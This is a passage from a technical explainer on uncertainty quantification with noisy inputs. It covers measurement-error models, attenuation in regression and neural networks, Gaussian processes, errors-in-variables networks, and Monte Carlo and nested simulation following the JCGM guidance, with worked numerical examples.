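After that the tangent rule breaks down as well. For a starting error of one millionth, it gives a spread of about 1,000 after 30 steps, although x always stays between 0 and 1. The actual standard deviation levels off at about 0.35, the spread of the values the map visits over a long run. By then the forecaster is practically as uncertain about the outcome as with no reading at all. The map has no randomness and the forecaster knows it exactly, but all of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric under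 the definition that fixes the available inputs.

A learned model's own mistakes also become noise in its inputs. *Uncertainty quantification and stability of neural operators for prediction of three-dimensional turbulence* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that predict the next state of a swirling fluid from the current one. It treats the error accumulated over earlier steps as part of the input noise of the next step, so epistemic error from one step enters the next just as a bad reading would. In the map, a model that was wrong by one millionth at every step would lose track of the true state at about the same time as a perfect model with a single starting error of that size, because the earliest mistakes grow the most and make up most of the total error.

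A chaotic system's exact state therefore can't be predicted far ahead, but its long-run statistics may still be predictable. A reading with six decimal places isn't precise enough to calculate the map's value after 50 steps, but the map's long-run mean of ½ and standard deviation of 0.35 don't depend on the reading. Zou and colleagues accordingly judge their networks by the fluid's total kinetic energy and how that energy is divided between large and small swirls. By these measures, some of the networks stayed stable for longer than large-eddy simulation, a conventional method that calculates the large swirls and approximates the small ones.

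## What a noisy reading says about the true input

The last section held the true input fixed and let the reading vary, but a forecaster knows the reading and not the true input. If the stopwatch shows 1.42 s, the true period could be 1.37 s or 1.47 s. To predict g, the forecaster needs to know how the true values are distributed for a given reading, which depends on how the error arose and on which true values are common.

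### Classical and Berkson error

The stopwatch has classical error, so its readings scatter around the true value. The reading is W = X + U, where X is the true value and U is an error independent of X. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blood pressure. Repeated readings from one patient differ because of the instrument, the operator and short-term changes in the patient's body.

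Berkson error is the reverse, X = W + U, with U independent of W. It typically occurs when someone sets or assigns a value instead of measuring it. For example, a biologist plans to sample a cell culture after 60 minutes and records "60", but the technician samples it after 58 or 63 minutes. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes another common source, in which researchers assign the average exposure of a group to each of its members. In *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, the groups are the inhabitants of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident.

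The two equations describe different populations, although they look like rearrangements of each other. Classical error makes the readings vary more than the true values, because the noise adds to their variance. With Berkson error, the true values vary more than the readings (*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*). For example, everyone on an island has the same assigned dose, but their true doses differ.

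Berkson error is easier for a forecaster to handle than classical error, because it is defined by how the true value scatters around the reading. With classical error, the forecaster has to work out that scatter.

### The variance of the outcome given a reading

The rule for extra information from an earlier section splits the variance of Y among cases with the same reading. Let the extra information be the true input X:

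Var(Y given W = w) = E[Var(Y given W and X)] + Var(E[Y given W and X])

where the outer mean and variance run over the true inputs of the cases with reading w.

The next step needs an assumption, which is that the noise carries no information about Y beyond what X already provides. Statisticians call such error non-differential. A stopwatch's jitter normally meets this condition, since someone who knows the true period learns nothing more about g from the reading. We can then drop W wherever X appears. The mean of Y for a known true input is f(X), so

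Var(Y given W = w) = E[Var(Y given X) given W = w] + Var(f(X) given W = w)

The first term is the average outcome noise, the variation among cases with the same true input. The second is the variance of f(X) among cases with that reading, which is input noise turned into aleatoric uncertainty. It would be zero for someone who knew X, and more training cases don't reduce it. The pendulum has no outcome noise, so the second term is the whole variance.

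The assumption that W adds no information about the outcome once X is known can fail. Sherlock and colleagues describe a study of cervical cancer and a herpes virus in which the less accurate of two blood tests made fewer mistakes about infection in women who had the cancer than in women who did not. In another study, total cholesterol, used as a stand-in for LDL cholesterol, was still related to heart disease after researchers adjusted for LDL. In both cases the reading carries information about the outcome that the true input does not, so the mean outcome for cases that share both X and W is no longer f(X).

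A forecaster who needs only the total variance doesn't have to know s_u. A network with a variance output, like Kendall and Gal's, can learn the sum of the two terms from recorded outcomes if training readings are as noisy as later ones. But its output doesn't show how much of the sum a better instrument would remove.

### Which true values lie behind a reading of 1

Suppose the true inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the readings have classical error with s_u = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value x behind a reading w is proportional to how common x is, multiplied by how often x produces the reading w:

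exp(−x²/2) × exp(−(w − x)²/(2 × 0.25))

The exponents add up to −½(x² + 4(w − x)²), which equals −½ × 5(x − 0.8w)² plus a term that does not contain x. So, given w, x has a normal distribution with mean 0.8w and variance 1/5 = 0.2.

The mean lies below a reading of 1 because moderate true values are more common than extreme ones. A true value of 0.5 needs an error of +0.5 to give a reading of 1, and a true value of 1.5 needs an error of −0.5. The two errors are equally likely, but there are 2.7 times as many cases near 0.5 as near 1.5. In general, the mean is λw and the variance is λs_u², where

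λ = Var(X) / (Var(X) + s_u²)

Suppose the outcome is f(x) = x². If a normal variable has mean μ and variance v, its square has mean μ² + v and variance 4μ²v + 2v². Given a reading of 1, the true input has μ = 0.8 and v = 0.2, so the outcome has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

A common shortcut is to scatter noise around the reading, as if the true value were equally likely to lie above or below it. This gives μ = 1 and v = 0.25, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.06. The variance is almost twice as large as before, though each calculation is correct for a different question.

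| Question | Distribution used | Mean of x² | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the outcomes of cases whose reading is 1? | Mean 0.8, variance 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| What results would the formula give for repeated readings of a true value of 1? | Mean 1, variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Linear propagation and its corrections, covered in the previous section, apply to the question in the bottom row, which is the right one for judging an instrument or a laboratory procedure. A forecaster with a single reading needs the top row. Using the bottom row instead would give the forecaster a mean that is too high and an interval that is too wide.

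The two answers agree when the error is Berkson, because the true value then scatters around the reading with variance s_u². They also nearly agree when the true values vary much more than the noise, because true values near the reading are then about equally common. If X had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, a reading of 1 would give a mean of 1.24 and a standard deviation of 1.06.

The simulated pendulums are close to this case. Half-metre pendulums with g spread evenly between 5 and 15 m/s² have true periods with a standard deviation of 0.23 s, about three times the stopwatch's jitter of 0.071 s. Short periods are somewhat more common than long ones, because equal steps in g change the period less when gravity is strong. Among the pendulums timed at 1.42 s, the true period averages 1.41 s, and g has a mean of 10.0 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.03 m/s². The five pendulums of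 the first section, whose periods lay evenly around the reading, had a mean g of 9.86 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.98 m/s².

### Why trained models come out too flat

A model trained on readings to minimise squared error learns m(w), the mean outcome at each reading, rather than f. In the normal example with f(x) = x, m(w) = 0.8w, so the model learns a slope of 0.8 instead of 1. With f(x) = x², it learns 0.64w² + 0.2, which is a flatter curve with a minimum of 0.2 instead of 0. Statisticians call this flattening "attenuation", and for a straight line the attenuation factor is the λ above.

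Even a flexible model's predictions vary too little when its inputs are noisy. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with more than 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy readings from the line y = 2x and compared its predictions on new noisy readings with the true outcomes. The slope of predictions against true outcomes was about 0.9 when the true inputs were spread three times as widely as the noise, 0.5 when the spreads were equal, and 0.1 when the noise was spread three times as widely as the inputs. A plain linear fit gave the same slopes. Changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights used to prevent overfitting, had no effect on the slope.

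Whether the flat slope is an error depends on whether the model will be used on noisy or clean inputs. A model with slope b has the error X − bW = (1 − b)X − bU, and its mean square is (1 − b)² + 0.25b². On clean inputs, the 0.25b² term disappears.

| Slope of the model | Squared error on readings with s_u = 0.5 | Squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, learned from noisy readings | 0.20 | 0.04 |
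| 1, the true relation | 0.25 | 0 |

The flattened model is therefore the best one for readings as noisy as its training data, but it is wrong for clean readings. A student who buys a better instrument should also retrain the model. Halving the noise to 0.25 cuts the squared error of the old slope from 0.20 to 0.08, and retraining, which raises the slope to 0.94, cuts the error further to 0.059. *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (2025) studies a learner who can pay for less noise at each prediction. The best predictor is different for each noise level, so the learner has to find out both how to predict at each price and which price is worth paying.

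The opposite mismatch occurs when a model trained on clean data later receives noisy readings. *Estimating Vertical Ocean Velocity from Horizontal Currents* (2026) tests this by adding noise of 1%, 5% and 10% of the natural variation to the inputs of models fitted to noise-free simulated currents. An earlier study by He and Mahadevan trained on noisy currents. Adding noise after training measures how a model that has learned f reacts to bad inputs, while training on noisy inputs measures how well a model can adapt to them. At 10% noise, the factor for a single input would still be 0.99, so a straight-line model would lose little by not adapting.

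*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that noise in one input also distorts what the model learns about the others. Suppose the outcome equals X, and the model receives a noisy reading of X with s_u = 0.5 and an exactly measured input C that has a correlation of 0.6 with X but no effect of its own. The best linear model gives the reading a weight of 0.72 and C a weight of 0.17. Including C lowers the squared error from 0.20 to 0.18 because it helps correct the noisy reading. However, anyone who interprets the weights as causal effects would wrongly conclude that C affects the outcome.

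Berkson error leaves the fitted slope of a straight line correct on average, because if X = W + U, the mean of X at a reading w is w. But it can flatten curves. Suppose the outcome follows a sine wave over time, and the actual sampling times differ from the planned ones with a standard deviation of 10% of the wave's period. Averaging over these timing errors shrinks the wave to 82% of its height. Sherlock and colleagues simulated several kinds of biological experiment with errors in the sampling times, and found that fits to oscillating systems consistently underestimated the amplitude. The errors hardly mattered for systems that do not oscillate, when there were several samples at each time and large natural differences between samples.

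### Recovering the true relation

Sometimes we need to estimate f itself, for instance because the next user will have a different instrument. Raymond Carroll and other statisticians have spent several decades developing methods to do this from noisy readings. One of them, regression calibration, replaces each reading with the mean true value given that reading, here 0.8w, and then fits the model as usual. Fitting Y against 0.8w recovers the slope of 1.

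Another correction is simulation extrapolation, in which the analyst adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the readings, refits the model each time and extrapolates the trend in the slope back to zero noise. In the example, the slope is 0.80 at the original noise variance, 0.67 at twice that variance and 0.57 at three times. A parabola through these three points gives a slope of 0.97 at zero noise.

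Both methods require the size of the noise. Repeated readings can provide it, because the difference between two independent readings of the same case has a variance of 2s_u². Without repeated readings, the analyst has to take it from a data sheet or assume it. It is less clear which corrections work best when the shape of f is also unknown. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* describes a blinded simulation study designed to compare them by STRATOS, an initiative that gives guidance on statistical methods.

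Ting adapts an old correction for straight lines, Deming regression, to neural networks. The method, LatentNN, gives every training case an adjustable number x that stands for its unknown true input. Training changes these numbers together with the network's weights to minimise

Σ (y − h(x))²/s_y² + Σ (w − x)²/s_u²

where s_y is the noise in the recorded outcomes. The first sum pulls each x towards a value that explains the outcome, and the second keeps it near the reading. When Ting repeated the experiment with equal spread and noise, the slope of predictions against truth rose from 0.5 to about 1. With three related inputs at the same noise level it rose only from 0.2 to 0.7. Ting recommends the method when the true inputs vary at least twice as much as the noise, and warns that a wrong value of s_u leads to too much or too little correction.

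These results need some care because Ting tuned LatentNN to bring the slope close to 1 but tuned the ordinary network to minimise its prediction loss. LatentNN still predicts from the noisy reading. When noise and spread are equal, predicting from such readings with the true slope of 2 gives twice the squared error of predicting with a slope of 1.

Ting's reason for accepting this comes from astronomy, where networks estimate a star's share of heavy elements from its noisy spectrum. The scale is logarithmic, so −2 means a hundredth of the Sun's share. If the training stars average −1 and the slope is 0.5, a star at −2 gets a prediction of about −1.5 on average, and astronomers may assign it to the wrong part of the galaxy.

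Ting calls this a bias, which is correct for a group of stars with the same true value. In the normal example, the flattened model's predictions for cases with a true value of 2 average 1.6, which is too low. But among cases with a reading of 2, the true value also averages 1.6, so the prediction is right on average. The bias therefore matters to somebody studying the rarest stars, but not to somebody predicting the next star's value from its spectrum alone.

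### Gaussian processes with noisy inputs

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of a new case from the recorded outcomes of similar cases, and gives a variance with the prediction. A function called the kernel defines how similar two inputs are. The standard Gaussian process treats inputs as exact.

*Gaussian Process Priors With Uncertain Inputs* deals with noise in the input of a new prediction. Girard, Rasmussen and colleagues wanted to forecast a time series several steps ahead, where each forecast becomes an input to the next. Their method passes on both the mean and the uncertainty of each forecast, and approximates the resulting distribution with a normal one.

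McHutchon and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, addressed noisy training inputs. The true input is W − U, so by the tangent rule

Y ≈ f(W) − f′(W)U + outcome noise

and the noise in the input acts like extra noise in the outcome with variance f′(W)²s_u². The slope comes from the curve that the Gaussian process has fitted. This also lets the method estimate s_u from the data, without repeated readings, because outcome noise has the same size everywhere while input noise widens the scatter only where the curve is steep. On a straight line the two can't be separated in this way. At the bottom of a bowl, the tangent rule has its usual defect and gives no extra noise at all.

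Other versions infer a distribution for each unknown true input, as *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models* (2014) does. This avoids the tangent approximation but requires much more computation.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty*, prove that for a straight-line relationship with a noisy input, a nominal 95% interval that allows only for outcome noise contains the true value less than 95% of the time. By their formula, the interval contains it 83% of the time if input and outcome noise contribute equally to the variance, and 62% of the time if input noise contributes four times as much.

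Their remedy represents each input as a distribution instead of a point. The kernel then compares two inputs by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. They report better coverage than with standard kernels on simulated data, a particle accelerator calibration and the paths of drifting ocean buoys. The gain should depend on some readings being noisier than others. If every reading has normal noise of the same size, the distance between two distributions is just the distance between their centres, and the kernel reduces to an ordinary one applied to the readings.

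### Errors-in-variables networks

*Aleatoric uncertainty for Errors-in-Variables models in deep regression* (Martin and Elster, 2021) extends the approach to Bayesian neural networks. The network is a function of the true input, and the reading is only evidence about that input. For each training case, the method draws five plausible true inputs from a normal distribution around the reading, runs the network on each, and averages the probabilities that the five runs assign to the recorded outcome. Training adjusts the weights to raise this average. The method uses dropout to vary the weights.

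To predict, the method again draws true inputs and weights. The variance of the outputs has two parts:

variance = E[variance over weights, for a fixed input] + Var(mean over weights, across inputs)

The first part is epistemic. The second is aleatoric and comes entirely from the input noise. Outcome noise is a separate term, which the user adds when predicting a recorded outcome and leaves out when predicting the true value f(X).

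Martin and Elster compared these networks with ordinary dropout networks on four simulated problems (a straight line, a parabola, a cubic and a sine curve) and nine real data sets, with ten training runs each. The predictions were nearly identical, except on one real data set about ship propulsion, where the new method was less accurate. Intervals based on total uncertainty contained the recorded outcomes about equally often for both kinds of network, close to the intended 95% of the time. But in the simulated problems, where the true curve was known, intervals from the new method contained the true value almost 95% of the time, and intervals from the ordinary networks did so far less often.

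That comparison uses only the ordinary networks' epistemic uncertainty, because they have no other estimate of how far off f(X) might be. Their estimate of outcome noise includes the effect of input noise. Martin and Elster also tested a Bayesian regression that used the correct formula for each curve, and its intervals were too narrow as well, so poor fit can't explain the result.

An earlier version of the work, Martin and Elster (2021), *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, uses two different simulated problems, a curve shaped like a Mexican hat and a wavy function of five inputs, and shows how the gap grows with the noise. The table gives the share of true values inside the nominal 95% intervals.

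| Noise in each input | Hat, new method | Hat, ordinary | Five inputs, new method | Five inputs, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 72% | 79% | 42% |

With five inputs, the new method's predictions had errors about 6% larger than the ordinary ones.

The user has to supply s_u. When Martin and Elster let the network learn it, training pushed it towards zero, because the network could fit the noisy readings directly. For almost all the real data sets, they assumed noise of 5% of each input's standard deviation, and without the true values they could not check whether the intervals were right.

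Their experiments also assume that all true values are equally common beforehand, so that the distribution of the true value is centred on the reading. This causes little error for the hat, because the true inputs had a standard deviation of 0.58, nearly six times the largest noise. The error grows with noisier readings. In the normal example with f(x) = x, a network trained in this way still learns a slope of about 0.8. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reading then gives predictions with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, but the true values behind a reading have a standard deviation of 0.45. A nominal 95% interval would contain the truth 92% of the time, and only 83% if the noise were as large as the spread of the true inputs.

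Martin and Elster's appendix contains the remedy, a formula for drawing the true input when true inputs follow a normal distribution around zero. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and s_u = 0.5, the draws for a reading of w have mean 0.8w and variance 0.2, as derived above. Because the draws already account for the noise, the network can learn the true slope of 1 instead of a flattened one, and still predict 0.8w with the correct standard deviation of 0.45. If the instrument improves, the user can change s_u in the formula and keep the same network.

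## Monte Carlo simulation and the reference value it gives

Martin and Elster's networks draw several plausible true inputs for one reading and use the spread of the outputs to measure the effect of the input noise. Metrologists do the same with formulas they know in advance, and call it the Monte Carlo method. It doesn't require the formula's slopes, and the output can have a distribution of any shape. When the formula and the noise are both known, the spread can also serve as a reference value for checking a network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

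### The procedure

JCGM published the standard version in 2008, as the first supplement to the GUM. It has six steps.

1. Write down the model f that turns the inputs into the output. For the pendulum this is g = 4π²L/T².
2. Assign a probability distribution to each input, or one joint distribution to inputs that depend on each other.
3. Choose the number of runs, M, and draw M sets of inputs at random from these distributions.
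4. Run the model on each set, which gives M outputs.
5. Sort the outputs from smallest to largest.
6. Report their mean as the estimate, their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty, and an interval that contains a stated share of them, usually 95%.

The supplement has rules for the second step in common situations. Someone who knows only a best value and its standard uncertainty uses a normal distribution. Someone who knows only a lower and an upper limit treats all values in between as equally likely. A length read to the nearest millimetre therefore gets a flat distribution 1 mm wide, which has a standard deviation of 1/√12 ≈ 0.29 mm.

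A few repeated readings require a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because so few readings leave the size of the noise uncertain. The student's five timings had a standard deviation of 0.073 s, so the t-distribution gives their mean a standard uncertainty of 0.046 s, compared with 0.073/√5 = 0.033 s from the usual formula.

Simulating dependent inputs takes little extra work. To generate two normal errors with correlation r and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, one draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂. The first error is σ₁z₁, and the second is σ₂(r z₁ + √(1 − r²) z₂).

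With a million sorted outputs, the 95% interval can run from the 25,000th to the 975,000th, leaving 2.5% of them on each side. For a lopsided distribution, JCGM also suggests the shortest interval that contains 95% of the outputs.

### How many runs

A second simulation would draw different inputs, so its results would differ slightly. The mean of M outputs with standard deviation s has a sampling error of s/√M, for the same reason that averaging timings reduces their noise. The relative sampling error of the standard deviation is about

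½ √((κ − 1)/M)

where κ is the kurtosis, the mean fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has κ = 3, which gives 1/√(2M). That is 7% for 100 runs, 0.7% for 10,000 and 0.07% for a million. Heavy tails make it larger. The square of a normal input centred on zero has κ = 15, so it takes seven times as many runs to reach the same accuracy.

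The ends of the interval also converge more slowly than the mean. For a normal output, each end of the 95% interval has a sampling error of 2.7s/√M, so estimating it as precisely as the mean takes about seven times as many runs. With 100 runs, only two or three outputs would fall beyond each end.

JCGM therefore recommends at least 10,000/(1 − p) runs, where p is the share of outputs inside the interval. For a 95% interval, this is 200,000 runs, with 5,000 outputs beyond each end. A million runs can often be expected to give the length of that interval correctly to one or two significant digits.

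No fixed number of trials is enough for every model, so the supplement also describes an adaptive procedure. The user runs batches of 10,000 trials, calculates the mean, the standard deviation and the two interval ends for each batch, and averages each of these four results over the batches. The user stops when twice the standard error of each average is no more than half a unit in the last digit to be reported. For a pendulum with 5% timing noise and an uncertainty reported as 1.0 m/s², two or three batches should be enough.

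A million runs of a simple formula take a few seconds on an ordinary computer. In one of the supplement's examples, sorting took 60% of the time. But a million one-hour runs of a fluid simulation would take 114 years. For such models JCGM suggests 50 or 100 runs. The user takes only the mean and standard deviation from them and assumes that the output is normal. This standard deviation is uncertain by 7 to 10%, but it still reflects the curvature of the model, which linear propagation ignores.

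### A stopwatch with 20% noise

If the string is exactly 0.5 m long, the true period is 1.42 s, and the stopwatch has normal noise with a standard deviation of 20%, we can work out by hand the 95% interval that a long simulation approaches. The calculated g falls steadily as the measured period rises, so the shortest 2.5% of the readings give the largest 2.5% of the results. The middle 95% of the readings lie between 0.608 and 1.392 times the true period, so the middle 95% of the results lie between 1/1.392² = 0.52 and 1/0.608² = 2.7 times the true g.

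| Timing noise | 95% interval from simulation | 95% interval from linear propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 to 1.23 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 20% | 0.52 to 2.7 | 0.22 to 1.78 |

At 20% noise, the linear interval is too low at both ends. About a tenth of the results lie above its upper end, and almost none lie below its lower end, because that would take a reading more than five standard deviations too long. The shortest 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 2.25 and is about a sixth shorter than the one in the table.

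JCGM recommends checking linear propagation against a Monte Carlo simulation whenever its validity is in doubt. Linear propagation passes if both ends of its interval agree with the simulation's to within half a unit in the last reported digit of the uncertainty. With 5% noise, the ends differ by 0.25 and 0.32 m/s². Linear propagation therefore passes if a student reports the uncertainty as 1 m/s² (a tolerance of 0.5 m/s²) but fails if the student reports it as 1.0 m/s² (a tolerance of 0.05 m/s²).

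With exactly normal noise, readings close to zero make the mean of g infinite, as noted earlier, and also its standard deviation. A typical simulation with a million runs at 20% noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the true g. But about one such simulation in seven contains a reading between −1% and 1% of the true period. That one reading gives a g at least 10,000 times the true value and raises the standard deviation to more than 10 times the true g.

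More runs don't help, because they make even shorter periods more likely to turn up. The interval barely changes, because one extreme output among a million hardly moves the 975,000th in sorted order. JCGM notes that some distributions have no mean or standard deviation, but that an interval always exists. In practice, the student would discard a reading close to zero, and the simulation should do the same by drawing from a distribution that excludes such readings. At 5% noise the mean is also infinite in theory, but a period near zero would be 20 standard deviations off, so no simulation would contain one.

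### When the slopes are zero

Linear propagation fails completely when the output depends on a product of two errors. In one of the supplement's examples, a laboratory compares a 100 g weight with a reference weight on a balance. Air buoys up the less dense weight more, so the result needs a correction of about

mass × (air density − 1.2) × (1/density of the weight − 1/density of the reference)

with densities in kg/m³. The best estimates are 1.2 for the air and 8,000 for both weights, so both brackets are zero. The slope with respect to any of the densities contains one of the brackets as a factor, so all three slopes are zero as well. Linear propagation therefore ignores the correction and gives an uncertainty of 0.054 mg. The air density could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3 and the density of the weight anywhere from 7,000 to 9,000, and when the simulation draws both, the uncertainty is 0.075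 mg, 40% more.

Adding second-order terms corrects the result in this example but not in the next one, where the output is the sum of two squared inputs. Each input has a best estimate of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005. The extra terms give the correct standard deviation for the output, 50 millionths. But assuming a normal distribution then gives a 95% interval from −98 to 98 millionths, although a sum of squares can't be negative. The simulation gives an interval from 0 to 150 millionths.

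Even a linear model can need a simulation. An example from JCGM adds four inputs with flat distributions, three with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 10. Linear propagation gives the exact standard deviation of the sum, 10.1, and assuming that the sum is normally distributed then gives an interval of ±19.9. But the distribution of the sum is nearly flat, like that of its widest input, and simulation gives a narrower interval of ±17.0.

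### Conditions for a valid reference

If the simulation uses the true function and the true noise distribution, the output spread is entirely aleatoric by definition, because it remains when the model is fully known. The only error in the estimated spread comes from the finite number of runs, and more runs can make that error as small as desired.

JCGM doesn't call its result aleatoric, and the result can include epistemic uncertainty because the distributions in the supplement express degrees of belief. For example, the flat distribution for the density of the 100 g weight describes ignorance about a single fixed number, so some of the 0.075 mg is epistemic. A reference value for aleatoric uncertainty needs distributions that describe only the variation from case to case.

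The simulation also needs the right input distribution, which for a forecaster is the distribution of true values behind a reading, derived in the previous section, and not noise scattered around the reading. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, discusses factories that predict the quality of a part from production data instead of measuring it. He thinks an experienced technician can choose suitable distributions in a measurement room, but finds the task daunting for data from shop-floor sensors, some of them uncalibrated.

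Correlations between inputs also affect the output's uncertainty. In the example with two squared inputs, a correlation of 0.9 raises the standard deviation of the output from 50 to 67 millionths. Linear propagation gives zero with or without the correlation.

If the recorded outcomes are noisy, the simulation has to add a random draw of that noise to each output. Suppose a network learns from values of g that another instrument measured with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and that input noise contributes 1.0 m/s². The standard deviation of the recorded outcomes is then √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12 m/s². If the reference left out the outcome noise, it would be 1.0 m/s², and a network's correct estimate of 1.12 m/s² would seem 12% too high.

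Finally, f must be correct. A pendulum that swings out to 60° has a period about 7% longer than the formula for small swings predicts, so using that formula makes g about 13% too low. A million simulated runs would determine the mean to within about 0.001 m/s², but that mean would still be 1.3 m/s² below the true value.

Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models*, tested a learned function in a case where the correct one is known. In an electrical circuit, a formula derived from Kirchhoff's laws gives an unknown resistance from three other resistances and two voltages. They trained a network on 5,000 simulated cases, and its typical error was 84 ohms. Then they measured a resistor of about 1,100 ohms and ran a million simulated input sets through both the formula and the network. The two results were incompatible. A second network, trained on 490,000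 cases, had a typical error of 17 ohms, and its result agreed with the formula. Most learned functions have no formula to compare with, and the simulation alone would not reveal an error like the first network's.

### Nested simulation

If the model contains a parameter θ that is only roughly known, a simulation that draws θ and the inputs together mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Nested simulation separates them with two loops. The outer loop draws many values of θ. For each value, the inner loop draws many noisy inputs and records the mean and variance of the outputs. As with a set of networks, the average of the inner variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the inner means is the epistemic part.

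For example, let y = θx, where θ and x are independent, each with mean 1, and have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. For a fixed θ, the inner mean is θ and the inner variance is 0.09θ². The mean of θ² is 1.04, so the average inner variance is 0.09 × 1.04 = 0.0936. The variance of the inner means is 0.04.

If we exchange the loops, the outer loop draws x and the inner loop draws θ. The average inner variance is now the epistemic part, 0.04 × 1.09 = 0.0436, and the variance of the inner means is 0.09.

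| Outer loop | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.0936 | 0.0400 | 0.1336 |
| x | 0.0900 | 0.0436 | 0.1336 |

The total is the same, but 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0036 has moved from one part to the other. This interaction variance arises because the effect of an error in x depends on θ. Learning θ exactly would remove 0.04 of the total, and measuring x exactly would remove 0.09. The remaining 0.0036 disappears only when both are known. If aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the model is fully known, θ belongs in the outer loop and the interaction counts as aleatoric.

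The interaction is less than 3% of the total here, but it can be as much as 100%. In the buoyancy correction, suppose the air density varies from day to day while the density of the weight is fixed but unknown. Both brackets have a mean of zero, so the inner means are always zero. The entire variance of the correction is then counted as aleatoric if the density of the weight is in the outer loop, and as epistemic if the air density is.

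Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, put the inputs in the outer loop. They train networks to predict where a proton beam deposits its energy in the body, as a fast substitute for simulations that follow individual protons. For each draw of the inputs, such as the position of a bone, they run the network many times with dropout and compute the variance over those runs. They call the average of these variances over the input draws epistemic, so it includes the interaction. In the example above, this would make the epistemic part 9% larger. Either order is valid, but estimates from different orders aren't directly comparable.

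The inner loop also needs enough runs. The mean of K inner outputs has its own sampling variance, equal to the inner variance divided by K, which inflates the variance of the means. For y = θx with K = 10, the epistemic part would be estimated as 0.04 + 0.0094 = 0.049, 23% too high. With K = 100 the excess is about 2%. Subtracting the average inner variance divided by K corrects this on average.

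### Learned models in metrology

JCGM's rules assume that the model's own error is negligible, which is often untrue of a trained network. Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) propose a nested simulation for such cases in *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*. They first calibrate the network like an instrument, comparing 30 predictions with each of many reference values to measure its bias and scatter. Then they draw M sets of inputs and run the network on each. Around each of the M outputs, they draw Q values from a normal distribution that represents the network's error there. They calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the interval from all M × Q values.

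This puts the input noise in the outer loop, but they report only the total, which doesn't depend on the order of the loops. The method also takes little compute, because the inner draws don't require running the network again.

The main example is the electrical output of a power plant, predicted from air temperature, air pressure, humidity and condenser vacuum. The estimate was 451.0 MW. Sensor noise contributed an uncertainty of 1.5 MW and the network contributed 0.6 MW, for a total of 1.7 MW.

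| Method | 95% interval for the output (MW) |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise only | 448.3 to 453.4 |
| Both parts, assuming a normal distribution | 447.8 to 454.4 |
| Nested simulation | 448.0 to 454.1 |

In a second example, a network estimated a battery's charge at 85.8%, with a total uncertainty of 1.5 percentage points. Sensor noise contributed 1.4 points and the network 0.3. The nested simulations took less than a second for the power plant in some settings, and five to ten minutes for the battery, whose network reads 300 successive values of voltage, current and temperature.

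The power plant interval may still be too narrow. The network's typical error on validation cases was 4.7 MW, and if errors in use were that large, an interval of about ±3 MW would contain the true output only about half the time. Some of the 4.7 MW comes from the 5% artificial noise that the researchers added to every input. For air pressure this is about 50 mbar, more than the whole 40 mbar range in the data, and a real barometer would be much more accurate. But if the plant's output also varies for reasons that the four inputs don't capture, the interval has to include that variation as outcome noise, which the scatter of the network's predictions doesn't measure.

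### Cheaper alternatives

When a model takes a lot of computation to run, it can be worth choosing the inputs deliberately instead of at random. Bubel and colleagues consider Monte Carlo sampling the most accurate of the methods they compare, but feasible only when each run takes little computation. They speed it up with Sobol points, which fill the input range more evenly than random draws. Their sparse cubature needs close to the smallest number of points that theory allows for a given degree of exactness.

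The three-point rule from an earlier section needs only three runs of the pendulum formula, at the true period and at √3 standard deviations on either side. The table compares the methods when only the period is noisy.

| Method | Model runs | Standard deviation of g at 5% noise | At 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear propagation | 1, plus the slope | 10.0% | 40% |
| Three-point cubature | 3 | 10.2% | 56% |
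| Monte Carlo simulation | 1,000,000 | 10.2% | About 70%, sometimes far more |

At 5% noise, cubature gives the standard deviation to within 0.04% using three runs, while a simulation would need about three million runs for the same accuracy. At 20% noise, cubature gives a plausible standard deviation of 56%, even though the quantity has no finite standard deviation. None of the cubature points lies near zero, so the result shows no sign of the problem. Cubature also provides no interval unless the user assumes a shape for the distribution.

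The advantage of a full grid over simulation shrinks as the number of inputs grows, because each added input triples the size of the grid. A simulation can estimate the standard deviation of a near-normal output to 1% accuracy with 5,000 runs, however many inputs there are. A full grid needs more runs than that once there are eight or more inputs. With sparse grids, this crossover comes at a larger number of inputs.

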